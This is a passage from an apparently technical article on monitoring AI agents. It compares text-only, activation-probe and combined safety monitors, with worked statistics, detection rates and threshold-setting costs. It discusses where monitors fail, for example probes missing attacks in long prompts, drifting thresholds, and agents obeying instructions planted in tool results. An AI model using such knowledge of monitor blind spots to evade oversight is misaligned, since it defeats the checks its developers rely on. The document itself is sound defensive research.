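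A developer can monitor text with little extra compute, which weakens the argument for switching to internal-state monitoring to save compute. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to assess the safety of each conversation immediately after it responds. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few more tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much actual misuse the method catches.

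Combining monitors may help because they make different mistakes, as the Google results suggest. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

However, combining monitors can increase false positives or limit detection. If the company flags a run whenever either monitor does, two monitors with 1% false positive rates can together flag up to 2% of harmless runs. To stay at 1%, the company has to make the thresholds stricter and lose some detections. Sending only suspicious runs to the text monitor avoids part of this problem, but the text monitor then doesn't check the runs the probe clears. If the probe clears 10% of harmful runs, the system misses at least 10%, however good the text monitor is.

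Neither argument settles the choice for a particular agent, but a developer can test it directly.

### A direct test

The test compares a text-only monitor, an internal-only monitor and a combined monitor on the same held-out tasks. The developer sets each monitor's threshold on separate harmless runs, aiming for the same false positive rate, and then records which harmful runs each monitor catches.

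Suppose the company tests the three monitors on 200 tasks with one harmful run each, at a false positive rate of 1%. The text-only monitor catches 120 of the harmful runs, the internal-only monitor 110 and the combined monitor 134. The paired counts for the text-only and combined monitors are:

| | Combined monitor catches | Combined monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Text-only monitor catches** | 112 | 8 |
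| **Text-only monitor misses** | 22 | 58 |

Only the 30 runs on which the monitors disagree affect the comparison. If b is the number that only the combined monitor catches, c the number that only the text monitor catches and n the total, then:

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The gain is 7 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 12.3 points. If the company treated the two paired detection rates as independent, the interval would run from −2.4 to 16.4 points, which includes zero.

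The same test can be used to decide whether to replace the text-only monitor. Suppose the internal-only monitor catches 26 runs that the text-only monitor misses, but misses 36 that the text-only monitor catches. Replacing the text-only monitor would then change the detection rate by −5 points, with an interval from −12.7 to 2.7. The company would have good reason to add the probe but not to remove the text-only monitor.

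These intervals assume that the 200 runs are independent. Suppose instead that they came from 20 tasks with ten runs each, and that two tasks accounted for the entire gain, with seven extra detections each, while gains and losses canceled within each of the others. The table would look the same, but the evidence would be much weaker. The company can measure how much weaker by repeatedly drawing 20 tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculating the gain. About 12% of the draws include neither of the two tasks and show no gain, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 17.5 points.

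Gao ran this kind of comparison in three settings. The monitors had to recognize high-stakes conversations, predict whether a model would refuse a request, or predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool result. The table gives detection rates at thresholds meant to keep false positives below 5%:

| What the monitor detects | Text only | Activations only | Both | Gain over text only, in points (95% interval) |
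|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 38% | 50% | 64% | 26 (15 to 43) |
| Refusals | 61% | 72% | 72% | 11 (8 to 14) |
| Obeying planted instructions | 5% | 5% | 3% | −3 (−8 to 0) |

The largest gain came in the setting with the weakest text monitor, which used only simple features of the wording. But the combined monitor also flagged more harmless conversations in that setting than the text monitor did (0.7% against 0.3%), so its threshold was effectively looser. The result for refusals is more convincing, because the text monitor there included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model and the combined monitor had fewer false positives than it did. The third setting, the only one that involved an agent, showed no gain, but it had only 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

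A gain from adding activations can mean that they added information about the label, or that they made information in the text easier to use. The developer can find out which by repeating the test with a text monitor that receives every token the model processed. If the gain disappears, the first text monitor probably lacked some of those tokens. If the gain remains and all runs come from one fixed model, the text already contained the information and the text monitor failed to extract it.

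If the test shows no gain, the text monitor's error may still be far above its floor. The probe may have read the wrong layers or had too few training examples, or both monitors may miss the same unsafe actions. The test may also have been too small. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the company could easily overlook a real gain of 3 points.

### Costs and reliability

Reading activations requires access to the agent's model while it runs. A company that uses a model through another company's API usually receives only text, so it would have to rely on the provider to run the probe.

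Extracting activations takes very little extra time once a team has access to them. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Gao found that recording one layer caused no measurable delay for single requests and added 0.067% to the time for batches of eight. These figures exclude the time needed to run the probe and review its alarms.

Training can be much more expensive, especially if the probe has to handle unfamiliar kinds of data. The standard probe that missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts had been trained only on short ones. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in its training, it missed only 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The probe they selected avoided this expense by scoring a prompt on its most suspicious short stretch of text instead of averaging over the whole prompt. Another design caught every attack in a long prompt but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts,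 so a developer who tested only for missed attacks would have chosen the wrong probe.

Thresholds can also stop working when the data changes. In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false positives gave 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20% for the text-only monitor, so this is not a reason to prefer text. If the new cases had resembled the ones used to set the threshold, the activation monitor would have had only about a 0.2% chance of a rate this high. But probes are also vulnerable to updates to the agent's model, which can change the activations and make the old threshold, or the whole probe, unreliable.

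Setting a threshold reliably takes many harmless examples. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. The chance that the false positive rate exceeds α is then at most (1 − α)^m. Keeping the rate below 5% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 tasks, and keeping it below 1% takes 299. In a fourth setting, with a web agent, Gao had only 23 harmless tasks and declined to set a threshold.

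A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold either. One activation monitor in the test with planted instructions had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

Internal-state monitors also have a floor, which depends on which activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues' probe missed about 1.4% of the recorded attacks when it read every layer of the model, and more when it read fewer layers. A developer who sees a probe stop improving can't tell whether it has reached its floor or is reading too little of the model. Estimating that floor would be at least as hard as estimating the floor for text, because a run's activations include thousands of numbers for every token.
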